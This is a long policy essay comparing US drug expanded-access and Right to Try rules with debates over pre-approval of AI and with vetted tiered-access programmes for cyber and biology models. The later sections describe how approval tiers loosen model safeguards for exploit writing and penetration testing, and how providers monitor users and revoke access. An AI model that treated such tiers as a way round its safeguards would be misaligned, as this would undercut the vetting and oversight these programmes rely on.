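# Expanded Access and Right to Try as Analogies for Access to AI

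## How patients in the United States can get unapproved drugs

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed tests of it in people and agreed that it is safe and effective. This is a pre-approval rule, meaning that a regulator must review test results and agree before anyone may release a product. For years before approval, a drug may work, but mostly only patients in its clinical trials can take it. Patients who cannot wait have had three other routes. Under expanded access, also called compassionate use, the FDA authorises treatment outside a trial. The parallel track, official policy from 1992, did the same for people with HIV, using drugs at an earlier stage of testing. Right to Try, a federal law of 2018, lets a patient, a doctor and a company go ahead without asking the FDA.

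People now cite these routes in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some opponents of AI licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before releasing a model, point to patients who died waiting for drugs. Other writers treat expanded access as a template for giving vetted users early access to models that developers withhold from the public. Both arguments depend on what the drug rules require.

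### How a drug reaches the market

Congress tightened those rules after disasters. In 1937, a liquid medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed 107 people because it contained a chemical common in antifreeze. The next year, Congress required manufacturers to prove that a drug was safe before selling it. It did not require proof that a drug worked until 1962, after the thalidomide scandal overseas, as Levi (1991) recounts in *Unproven AIDS Therapies*, a history of the FDA's early AIDS decisions.

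A drug's sponsor, the company or institution developing it, tests it in the laboratory and in animals, then files an investigational new drug application (IND). Trials in people may begin 30 days later unless the FDA objects. Phase 1 looks for a safe dose, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers, though trials of very toxic drugs use patients instead. Phase 2 gives the drug to between 100 and 300 patients and begins to test whether it works, typically by comparing them with a control group on a placebo or the standard treatment. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand patients, enough to show some of the rarer side effects. The sponsor then submits all the results and the FDA decides whether to approve the drug. *Expanding Access to Investigational Therapies for HIV Infection and AIDS* (Nichols, 1991), the summary of an Institute of Medicine conference, gives figures from 1990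 of roughly one, two and three years for the three phases, and nearly three more years for approval. By Levi's count at the time, 29 per cent of drugs went no further than phase 1 and another 39 per cent failed in phase 2. When a drug has just passed phase 1, doctors know roughly what dose a person can tolerate but very little about whether the drug helps.

### Expanded access

Doctors gave patients investigational drugs (drugs still in testing) long before the FDA wrote its first explicit regulation on the practice in 1987. Nichols writes that from 1962 until the early 1980s, a doctor telephoned the FDA, and an official would agree if the manufacturer and doctor were willing, the patient consented, and there was some reason to think the treatment was not an outright fraud or poison. This was quick, but it worked only for patients whose doctors knew which drugs were under study. The present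 framework dates from the FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2009).

A request today starts with the patient's doctor, who has to establish that the patient cannot enter a trial and that no approved treatment is suitable. The doctor then asks the sponsor for the drug. A sponsor that agrees will usually write a letter allowing the FDA to consult data the agency already has on the drug, since the doctor has no toxicology or manufacturing records to send. Without the letter, the doctor must find and submit those records. The form for a single patient takes 45 minutes on average, according to the FDA's current guidance, *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use Questions and Answers* (2026).

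FDA staff then weigh the request. The doctor must have judged that the drug probably poses no greater risk to this patient than the disease does, but the agency makes its own assessment, and it may know more than the doctor or even the company. Much of what it knows is in confidential files, so it can refuse a request without the doctor seeing the evidence. Treatment under a new application may begin after 30 days, or earlier if the FDA gives notice. In an emergency, an official can authorise treatment by telephone, and the written application follows within 15 working days.

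An institutional review board, the committee that reviews the ethics of research on human subjects at a hospital or university, must also approve the treatment in advance. For a single patient, the FDA accepts the chair's agreement in place of the full board's approval. In an emergency, the doctor may treat the patient first and notify the board within five working days. The patient must give informed consent, knowing that the drug is investigational and its safety and effectiveness are uncertain.

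Once treatment begins, the doctor reports adverse events to the sponsor, and the sponsor files safety reports with the FDA. If the programme lasts a year or more, the sponsor also files an annual report. After a single patient's treatment ends, the FDA receives a written summary of the results, including side effects. Doctors who file the application themselves, as they typically do for single patients, also take on the sponsor's reporting duties.

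Whatever the number of patients, the FDA must make three findings before it authorises expanded access. They stand in section 312.305(a) of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and in plain words they are:

1. The patient has a serious or immediately life-threatening disease, and no comparable or satisfactory alternative exists.
2. The potential benefit justifies the potential risks, and those risks are not unreasonable given the disease.
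3. Supplying the drug will not interfere with the trials that could support its approval, or otherwise compromise its development for that use.

A lasting illness that substantially impairs daily life can count as "serious" even if it isn't life-threatening. The rule against interfering with a drug's development differs from the other requirements because it protects future patients rather than the one making the request. Under this rule, the FDA could in principle refuse a patient who has no other hope and a good chance of benefit. The FDA may also refuse kinds of requests it used to grant if it learns that expanded access is impeding a drug's development.

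Expanded access programmes are of three types: a single patient, an intermediate group, and a treatment protocol for widespread use. The FDA requires more evidence as more people are exposed to the drug. For an intermediate group, it requires enough safety data to justify a trial of about the same size, plus preliminary clinical evidence that the drug works or at least has a plausible pharmacological effect. For a treatment protocol, controlled trials must be under way or complete, and the sponsor must be actively seeking approval. If the disease is serious, the evidence would ordinarily come from phase 3 trials or compelling phase 2 results. If it is immediately life-threatening, the FDA requires only a reasonable basis to conclude that the drug may be effective and would not pose an unreasonable and significant risk. When the FDA receives many single-patient requests for the same drug,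 it may ask the sponsor to merge them into a larger programme.

### AIDS and the parallel track

The FDA issued the 1987 regulation during the AIDS epidemic. AZT, approved that March, was then the only licensed drug against HIV, and many patients could not tolerate it or got worse while taking it. AIDS activists complained that the FDA wanted nearly as much evidence for a treatment protocol as for full approval. In their view, the new rule only gave patients access in the months between the last trial and the agency's decision.

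ACT UP (the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power), a direct-action group based in New York, had a committee that knew drug trials well. In April 1988, Levi reports, the committee proposed a different plan to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the lead federal institute for AIDS research. Under this plan, at the start of phase 2, a drug would go to volunteers in the controlled trial and, on a parallel track, to patients who were ineligible for the trial and had no reasonable alternative. At an ACT UP protest on 11 October 1988, more than a thousand demonstrators besieged the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. That same month the agency announced rules to speed the approval of drugs for life-threatening diseases, which a White House task force on deregulation had also been urging.

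Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, at first held the usual scientific view that wider access must not compete with controlled trials, but conversations with activists changed his mind. He came to think that trials need not suffer if the parallel track took only people who could not join one. The track also had a practical advantage, because some trial patients were not following the protocols, and people who could get a drug another way would have less reason to enrol in a trial whose rules they did not intend to follow. In June 1989 Fauci endorsed the idea in a speech in San Francisco without warning the FDA, which alone had the legal power to carry it out.

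The first candidate was ddI (dideoxyinosine), which had just completed phase 1 trials. Activists wanted it for anyone willing to take an informed risk, while the FDA and the sponsor, Bristol-Myers, wanted a fairly narrow release. At a meeting in New York in late July, the parties agreed to provide it to patients with "no other options", then spent two months arguing over what that meant. The government announced the outcome on 28 September 1989. Phase 2 trials would enrol 2,600 patients, a treatment protocol would supply people who could not tolerate AZT, and an open safety study would supply people for whom AZT was not working. Neither access programme would admit anyone who could get into a trial.

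A general policy took longer. The draft that the government published in May 1990, which Nichols describes, accepted weaker evidence of effectiveness than a treatment protocol needed, but it tied early access closely to the trials:

- the sponsor had to be able to make enough of the drug for both;
- phase 2 enrolment had to start before the parallel release or together with it;
- the sponsor had to estimate the effect on trial recruitment and plan how to monitor the trials' progress;
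- a safety board would compare results from the two tracks, and could recommend stopping either.

Many community doctors had no local ethics board, so the draft proposed a single national panel to do the ethics reviews. The final policy appeared on 15 April 1992.

The FDA's *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval of New Therapies Related to HIV/AIDS* lists more than 21,000 people enrolled for ddI between 1989 and 1991, 12,551 for d4T (stavudine) between 1992 and 1994, and 29,430 for 3TC (lamivudine) between 1993 and 1995. The ddI programmes reached about eight times as many people as the phase 2 trials had places for, and researchers argued in the press over whether this left the trials short of volunteers.

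Not all of these patients got their drugs through the parallel track policy. As of March 1998, d4T was the only drug that any sponsor had submitted under it. The ddI release came before the policy existed, and the 3TC figure is for expanded access in general. Ellen Cooper, who led the FDA's antiviral division during the ddI talks, argued that the agency had always had the power to release drugs early and that the ddI programme already was parallel track. On that view, officials in 1989 became willing to use their existing rules earlier and more widely, and the enrolment record tends to support this.

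### The Right to Try Act

Expanded access and the parallel track both required the FDA's permission, and the Right to Try campaign set out to remove that requirement. The Goldwater Institute, an Arizona think tank, takes credit for helping to pass 41 state laws for this purpose, according to *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026), an article by FactCheck.org. Congress then passed the *Right to Try Act of 2017* (2018), which became law on 30 May 2018.

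To qualify under Right to Try, a patient must have a life-threatening disease, have exhausted approved treatments and be unable to take part in a trial of the drug. A doctor must certify the last two conditions, and the manufacturer may not pay the doctor directly for doing so. The patient or a legal representative must consent in writing. A serious disease that is not life-threatening can qualify a patient for expanded access but not for Right to Try.

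To qualify for Right to Try, a drug must meet four conditions. It must have completed a phase 1 trial, and the FDA must not have approved it for any use. The sponsor must have applied for approval or be running a trial meant to supply the main evidence of effectiveness. Development must still be active, with no clinical hold, which is an FDA order stopping a trial. This gives the FDA some indirect power, since a hold makes the drug ineligible.

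For drugs and patients that qualify, the Act removes most of the requirements of expanded access. The FDA's *Right to Try* states that the agency does not review or approve requests and that an ethics board does not have to either. Written consent is still required, but the U.S. Code's *Investigational drugs for use by eligible patients* exempts these drugs from the federal regulations on what a consent form must contain. A few rules for investigational drugs still apply. The label must identify the drug as investigational, and the sponsor may not promote it as safe or effective or charge more than its direct costs.

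The Act also limits how the FDA may use the results. The agency may not delay a drug's approval because of a patient's outcome under Right to Try, or count the outcome against the drug, unless the sponsor asks it to consider the outcome or an official no lower than the director of the relevant FDA centre finds in writing that the outcome is critical to judging the drug's safety. A sponsor can therefore have good outcomes considered and keep bad ones out of the review, except those found critical to safety.

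The worry behind this clause is reasonable. In March 1990, newspapers reported a much higher death rate among ddI patients in expanded access than among those in the trials. The FDA, the sponsor and patient advocates attributed most or all of the difference to how sick the expanded access patients had been at the start. A company might well fear that such deaths would keep a good drug from being approved. The Act addresses that fear by restricting the evidence the FDA can use, but the FDA could instead take into account how ill the patients were.

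The Right to Try Act also protects sponsors and manufacturers that comply with it from liability to patients harmed by the drug. Doctors and dispensers have the same protection unless they act recklessly, with gross negligence or with intent to harm. Sponsors must give the FDA an annual summary of the number of doses and patients, the diseases treated and any known serious adverse events. The FDA posts a consolidated report of these summaries.

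In June 2026 Representative Andy Biggs and Senator Ron Johnson introduced bills that would go further, opening a similar route to treatments designed for an individual patient (Rossmann 2026, *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill*).

### The sponsor's power to refuse

None of these routes requires a sponsor to provide a drug. The FDA's guidance states that the agency "cannot compel a sponsor" to provide expanded access. Since 2016 federal law has required companies to publish their policies on such requests, but under that law a published policy doesn't guarantee anyone a drug. Bristol-Myers had no legal duty to release ddI. The Right to Try Act explicitly protects sponsors from liability for refusing, and the Senate attached a statement that the law creates no entitlement and no "positive right". The NYU Working Group on Compassionate Use & Preapproval Access says in its *Frequently Asked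 Questions* that patients have a right to ask for a drug under both expanded access and Right to Try, but no right to receive it. In practice companies turn patients down far more often than the FDA does.

The courts have not recognized such a right either. The Abigail Alliance, a patients' group, sued the FDA for access to drugs that had passed phase 1 trials. In 2007 the full federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that terminally ill patients have no constitutional right to these drugs, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year. The Alliance was challenging the government's prohibition, so even if it had won, its members would still have needed a company willing to supply the drugs.

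| Route | Who decides | Who may refuse | What is reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded access | Patient, doctor and sponsor agree; the FDA authorises; an ethics board approves (afterwards, in an emergency) | Doctor, sponsor, FDA or ethics board | Adverse events and safety reports during treatment; annual reports for longer programmes; a final summary for single patients |
| Parallel track (1990 draft terms) | The FDA allows the sponsor's programme; a national ethics panel oversees it; doctors enrol eligible patients | Doctor, sponsor, FDA or ethics panel | Limited safety and outcome data, for a board to compare with the trials |
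| Right to Try | Patient, doctor and sponsor | Doctor or sponsor; the FDA only indirectly, by a clinical hold | One annual summary: doses, patients, diseases treated, known serious adverse events |

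## The argument that holding back AI costs lives

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that the Trump administration was studying an executive order on new AI models. Models that might create security vulnerabilities would go through a process and be released once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The immediate worry was Anthropic's Mythos model, previewed the month before, which could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software. Anthropic had given it only to a handful of partner companies.

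Federal officials were already testing some models before release, by agreement with the developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department unit with about 30 staff, had carried out 40 evaluations by then, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*. Hassett's comparison implied a stronger rule, under which models would need approval before release, as drugs do.

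Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, soon softened the remark, and an executive order followed in June. The idea still has supporters. In October, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style approval system, as Shibu (2026) reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* supports the idea by citing the elixir sulfanilamide poisonings of 1937, which review might have prevented. Opponents cite the deaths that review causes.

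### Deaths from delay

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay written in answer to Hassett, opens with the example of beta blockers, now a common treatment for high blood pressure. By its account, the FDA first approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites expert estimates that these and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year, and broader estimates that FDA delays cause tens of thousands of deaths a decade. Even the low end is a lot of deaths, but the figures are loose. Thousands of deaths a year from late beta blockers would by themselves come to tens of thousands in a decade, which would leave few to attribute to delays in all other drugs.

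The essay also discusses the 1988 AIDS protest, slow COVID tests, and the years when the FDA stopped companies from giving customers health information from their own DNA. It explains all three by who gets blamed. When a drug has an unexpected effect, people blame the officials who approved it. When an effective drug arrives late, thousands may die, but nobody can say which of them it would have saved, and nobody blames the FDA. Critics call these uncounted dead the "invisible graveyard". Even an able, well-meaning official who fears blame will ask for one more study.

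The writers then apply this to AI, pointing out that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, while AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. But laboratory work and trials take up most of those years. On the 1990 figures, the FDA's own review took nearly three years. AI developers would wait as long as drug companies only if the law also required equally long trials.

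Their boldest claim is that delaying a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, could do more harm than delaying a treatment. A late drug hurts patients with one disease, while a late frontier model holds up everything people would have built on it. The essay's examples include reading scans, discovering drugs, and finding fraud and software flaws. This is the strongest part of the essay, but a model with more uses can also do harm in more ways, and they acknowledge "some dangerous uses".

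Ross Marchand, who runs the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, made a similar argument in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), published in the Washington Examiner on the day of Hassett's remark. Marchand fears that officials would block AI services "capable of saving countless patients' lives" on a hunch that they might one day give bad information. His evidence is that the FDA approved 46 new drugs of one main type in 2025, about as many as ten years earlier, while the number of drugs in testing had grown from around 11,000 before COVID to more than 14,000. Approvals may have stayed flat because the agency is slow or because more candidates fail (about two thirds had failed by the end of phase 2 in Levi's count), and Marchand's totals don't show which.

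Opponents of AI licensing have also argued against it without claiming that delay causes deaths. The writers who answered Hassett had attacked licensing three years earlier in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. The paper argued that a single AI regulator would need expertise in every industry, that the leading companies would capture it, and that formal sign-offs would slow down products that change weekly or even daily. It didn't mention drug delays, and it even listed the FDA among the existing agencies whose recall powers made a new regulator unnecessary.

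In October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented are "a form of murder" (Andreessen, 2023). He named car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire as causes of death that AI could fix. The manifesto also endorses "accelerationism". In the AI debate, an accelerationist is someone who wants AI developed and released faster, with little or no need for prior permission.

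Writers who invoke Right to Try by name for AI models are hard to find. The Mercatus Center's *The Right to Try and the Future of the FDA* comes closest. It argues for extending the idea beyond dying patients through "permissionless innovation", which means letting people experiment without much prior restraint, but its subject is medicine. Advocates for AI use other slogans. Barkley and Chinault, of the Abundance Institute, defend "right to compute" laws, which would protect people who build and use AI from having to ask the government first. Frazier (2026), in *America's Forgotten Secret to Innovation*, wants the country to try first and regulate later, as it did with steamboats. By Frazier's account, Congress aimed its 1838 steamboat safety law at the engineers instead of the boilers, and fourteen years of preventable deaths followed.

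Right to Try and the complaint about FDA delay support different rules. Right to Try leaves approval in place for everyone else, and its risk falls mainly on the patient who accepts it. The complaint about delay concerns access for the whole public, so anyone making it has to show that requiring approval causes more deaths than it prevents.

### When waiting is worth it

The answer to Hassett insists that any safety evaluation should count the benefits it delays. That is a fair demand, and it leads to a simple rule: waiting is worthwhile if the harm that review prevents exceeds the benefit lost in the meantime. Counted in lives, waiting is worthwhile when

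(cut in the chance of an accident) × (deaths in the accident) > (lives saved per year) × (years of delay).

Suppose a new AI tool would save 10,000 lives a year and review delays it by six months, so 5,000 people die because of the delay. The accident that reviewers fear would kill a million people. Since 5,000 is 0.5 per cent of a million, review saves more lives than it loses only if it cuts the chance of the accident by more than half a percentage point, say from 1 per cent to below 0.5 per cent. The result depends heavily on the inputs, as these other invented cases show.

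| Invented case | Lives lost to the delay | Deaths in the accident | Cut in the chance of the accident needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 percentage points |
| Review takes one month | 833 | 1,000,000 | 0.08 points |
| The tool has only a one-in-three chance of working | 1,667 | 1,000,000 | 0.17 points |
| The tool would save 200,000 lives a year | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 points |
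| The accident would be much smaller | 5,000 | 20,000 | 25 points |

The third case corrects a bias in the graveyard argument. People cite beta blockers because they turned out to work, but a regulator reviewing a new product doesn't yet know whether it will work, and many drugs fail. A delay also deprives people only of the product's added benefit over what they can already use. If regulators hold up one frontier model, its would-be users still have the previous one.

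Hardly anyone knows these numbers for AI. The length of the delay is the easiest to determine, because a legislature could set a deadline. For drugs, researchers can estimate the lives saved per year after the fact by multiplying the benefit measured in trials by the number of patients who went without the drug. No such estimate exists for frontier models. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the accident's size, its likelihood or how much a review would reduce the risk.

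Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute treats this ignorance as a reason to reject the FDA model. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that a drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks are measurable, whereas a language model can receive a nearly infinite range of inputs and its failures are "unknown unknowns", so a certificate of safety would give false comfort. If testing does find little, review barely reduces the risk and the delay achieves little. But Lyons also praises Anthropic for discovering the danger of Mythos through in-house testing, so testing evidently finds something. His better point is that Anthropic did this without a government mandate. The calculation should therefore include only the risk that an official review would remove beyond what the company's own tests remove, which is even harder to estimate. Ignorance doesn't favour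 release either, because someone who can't estimate the risk can't say that it is below the break-even point.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the same trade to all of humanity. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding on risky surgery, because about 170,000 people die every day while the world waits. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and 1,400 years with it, unless launching it kills everyone. If the chance of that is *x*, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The limit is that high mainly because the model assumes people would live so much longer. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be one in three.

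That model compares only launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, the best plan depends on how high the risk starts and how fast it falls. Launching at once is usually best if the starting risk is low, but a higher risk favours waiting, typically for a single-digit number of years, which is longer than the six months in the invented example. The best wait is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the danger soon passes, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

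Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. Olle Häggström, who is 58, thinks his own chance of reaching 65 depends heavily on whether AI kills him first. He calls the accelerationist position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### Would the AI have saved lives?

Every version of the argument assumes that the AI held back would have worked. In a newspaper essay, Frazier imagines a St. Louis start-up in 2028 whose model spots pancreatic cancer six months earlier than the best radiologists, but a clumsy state law keeps the model in the lab. The obituaries, he writes, will say "Cure delayed". His story takes it as given that the model works, but someone would have to test whether a real model detected the cancer that early and whether six months' warning kept patients alive.

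*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, software determined whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, and helped the readers spot cancers. Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, without raising more false alarms.

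The researchers mainly wanted to compare rates of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings because the screening missed them or they grew afterwards. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group, 12 per cent lower than the 1.76 in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, as the data fit anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that AI was no more than 20 per cent worse, and they did. The cancer news site ecancer nevertheless reported that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12 per cent.

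This is good evidence that AI can help radiologists find cancer, but weaker evidence that it saves lives, because none of these figures measures deaths. The software was also a specialised medical product, not a frontier model. There is no obvious reason why a rule like the one Hassett described, for models that might create security vulnerabilities, would have applied to it.

Opponents of pre-approval can also cite the trial. The first women joined in April 2021 and the full results came out in January 2026, by which time several generations of frontier models had been released and replaced. The Cato Institute makes this point about medical software, which the FDA regulates. Reviews can last up to a year while new models appear every few months, so a product may be out of date by the time the agency clears it. The complaint about delay therefore applies to existing regulation of medical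 AI, but it is still a prediction about what pre-approval would do to frontier models.

### Access and answers

In The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, Gregg Gonsalves, a veteran of ACT UP, objects to how patient groups that want looser drug approval use the 1988 protest. His objection applies equally to the essay against Hassett. Gonsalves agrees that the FDA of the time was "sclerotic, slow, and conservative", and that the activists first aimed to speed it up. They then found that many of the drugs waiting for approval didn't work, or didn't work well enough, so they studied trial design and pushed for better trials as well as for the parallel track. Their motto, he writes, was "Access AND answers".

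Gonsalves regrets that the early slogan "the FDA is killing us" gave opponents of regulation the emotional appeal they had lacked. He also argues that permission to sell is the only reward the FDA can offer a company for finishing its studies, so granting it early gives the company less reason to finish. Gounder, in *Medical freedom is a market, and it is selling you control*, makes a similar complaint about the current push for a "Right to Try 2.0", which in her view keeps the access but drops the research into whether the drugs work. Neither of them defends making patients wait for full approval. Gonsalves wants large expanded access programmes back, with trials running alongside them. For AI, the equivalent would be to let some people use a model early while others test it, rather than releasing it to everyone without review.

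The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, uses the point about rewards to argue for an approval process for AI. Its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies produce evidence because they can't enter the market without it, whereas large technology firms can treat fines as a routine expense. The institute also thinks that AI policy has focused on risks and neglected whether the products work. Regulators have to weigh benefits against harms, and the institute says clear evidence of AI's specific benefits is missing. On this view, an approval process would supply the figure for AI's benefits that the graveyard argument lacks.

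AI Now concedes that the test would be harder to apply to AI than to a drug. Researchers can check a drug against an agreed result, such as survival, but makers of general-purpose models seldom make claims specific enough to check. A system that does well in controlled conditions may also fail in use. The extra paperwork could be a heavier burden for start-ups, as opponents of licensing say.

The FDA's record with AI raises a further doubt. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked up every AI medical device the agency had allowed onto the market by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time, and only three had a study of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Lunde partly blames rules that allow a device onto the market because it resembles an earlier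 one. Approval produces evidence of benefit only when the regulator requires it. Hassett spoke of models "proven safe", which is what Congress required of drugs between 1938 and 1962. Gonsalves notes that when the FDA later reviewed the drugs it had approved on those terms, it judged a third of them ineffective.

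## Early access to restricted AI models compared with expanded access

AI companies already let some users do things with their models that the public can't. This is called tiered access, and the level of capability each group of users gets depends on vetting, purpose and risk. It works much like expanded access, in that someone with a good reason asks the maker for a product that is unreleased, or released only in a restricted form, and accepts conditions in return. The similarity is only structural. Anthropic and OpenAI don't present their programmes as a kind of compassionate use, and there are few, if any, explicit proposals to copy the drug rules for AI.

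The programmes cover cybersecurity and biology, where much of the useful knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can serve both good and harmful purposes. A security team proving that a software flaw is real has to write much the same code as a criminal exploiting it. Their requests to a model may look identical, so the companies check who is asking.

### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic warned that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely. It withheld the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing to give access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic said it wanted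 to give defenders "a head start".

Glasswing grew by invitation, and in June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. In October Anthropic opened Mythos models to applicants through its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had only loosened the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. Organisations may apply for any of three tiers, and individuals with a paid plan may apply for the lowest. Glasswing's members move to the highest tier and need no new approval for current models, according to an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The same version gives reasons for refusing an applicant. For example, Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the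 capability on or repurpose it.

Vetted access has also changed since April, when it gave users a model that the public couldn't use at all. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Approval now removes some of those safeguards.

The current terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* allow the company to narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic also requires most users in the programme to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse.

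In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, proposed legislation for frontier AI and described steps the company had taken voluntarily. For example, Anthropic had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the software that detects and blocks dangerous requests (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). If the pause lasts, vetted access could again be the only way for outsiders to use Anthropic's best model, as it was in April.

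### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI gave more people access from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber early in 2026 and added tiers in April, the highest of which included GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the programme with Mythos Preview, which was available to only about 40 organisations. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products, and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

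Blue is open to individuals, but it now offers less than it used to. When GPT-5.5 was the standard model, ordinary approval loosened its safeguards, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* recommended that level to most defenders. Under the current terms in OpenAI's help pages, Blue approval leaves the standard safeguards in place on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. An organisation needs Red to loosen those safeguards.

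OpenAI runs the service, so it can in practice cut off a customer's access. A customer's administrators can also switch off access for their staff. The programme's terms allow OpenAI to impose further requirements or limits and to go to court. They also require most customers who break the rules to cover what OpenAI owes third parties as a result. OpenAI relies on this contract to protect itself, whereas the Right to Try Act protects drug sponsors from patients' claims.

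The biology programme is harder to enter. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts only select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and they request an application through their account representative. OpenAI monitors approved users for abuse, but its description of the programme doesn't explain who can revoke access or on what grounds. OpenAI says it is still building the programme, and it now offers life scientists two other routes. One is GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model that left its research preview in September and is available worldwide to eligible organisations, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The other, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, lets vetted organisations use its mainline models for legitimate biological work. Anthropic also runs a verification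 programme for life scientists.

The table lists the terms of the two cyber programmes and the Special Access Program. A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and its work is called penetration testing.

| Programme and tier | Who may apply | What the company checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business registration; the security work; basic account security | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is real |
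| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | The above, plus evidence of testing skill or credentials, background checks and stricter security | Penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | An in-depth review with the US government; authority to test such systems; what the tier below can't do | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
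| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, businesses, governments | Identity, risk, intended use, ability to help cybersecurity more broadly | Fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses and other enterprises | The same factors | Fewer refusals on the newest models; specialised cyber models, the latest by separate approval |
| OpenAI, Life Science Research Special Access | Select institutions with a service agreement | Biosafety and security controls; intended use | More detailed answers in dual-use areas, with weapons work still blocked |

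### The government's part

Hassett's comparison with the FDA had suggested that officials would soon decide when such models could be released. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives officials much less power than that. It directs them to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

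Officials must design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer that joins can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners' early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Under the order's terms, this part cannot be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

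The FDA also has 30 days to consider a new application for expanded access, but it can refuse. The order lets the government look at a model early but gives it no power to stop the release. An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to the analysis, the order is unlikely to change much, since most major developers already had testing agreements with the Commerce Department.

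That is probably right about the order, but it understates the government's power. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time in 2026. Anthropic later announced that export controls on the model had been lifted and that it had restored access for some US organisations "following the US government's approval". So officials had something like a veto over that model, though through export controls rather than a licensing scheme.

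### A proposal for public control of the tiers

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, arrive at a similar design without mentioning drugs. They propose three tiers:

- **AI for Learning** covers deliberately limited systems for students, teachers and the public. Anyone may use them anonymously, and developers may publish the weights, the files that let people run and alter a model themselves.
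- **AI for Exploration** covers more capable systems for research and business. Users register and accept rules, with stricter controls as capability rises.
- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** covers the most capable systems. Only vetted organisations may use them, for vetted purposes. The operator logs their use and can revoke access, and nobody may publish the weights.

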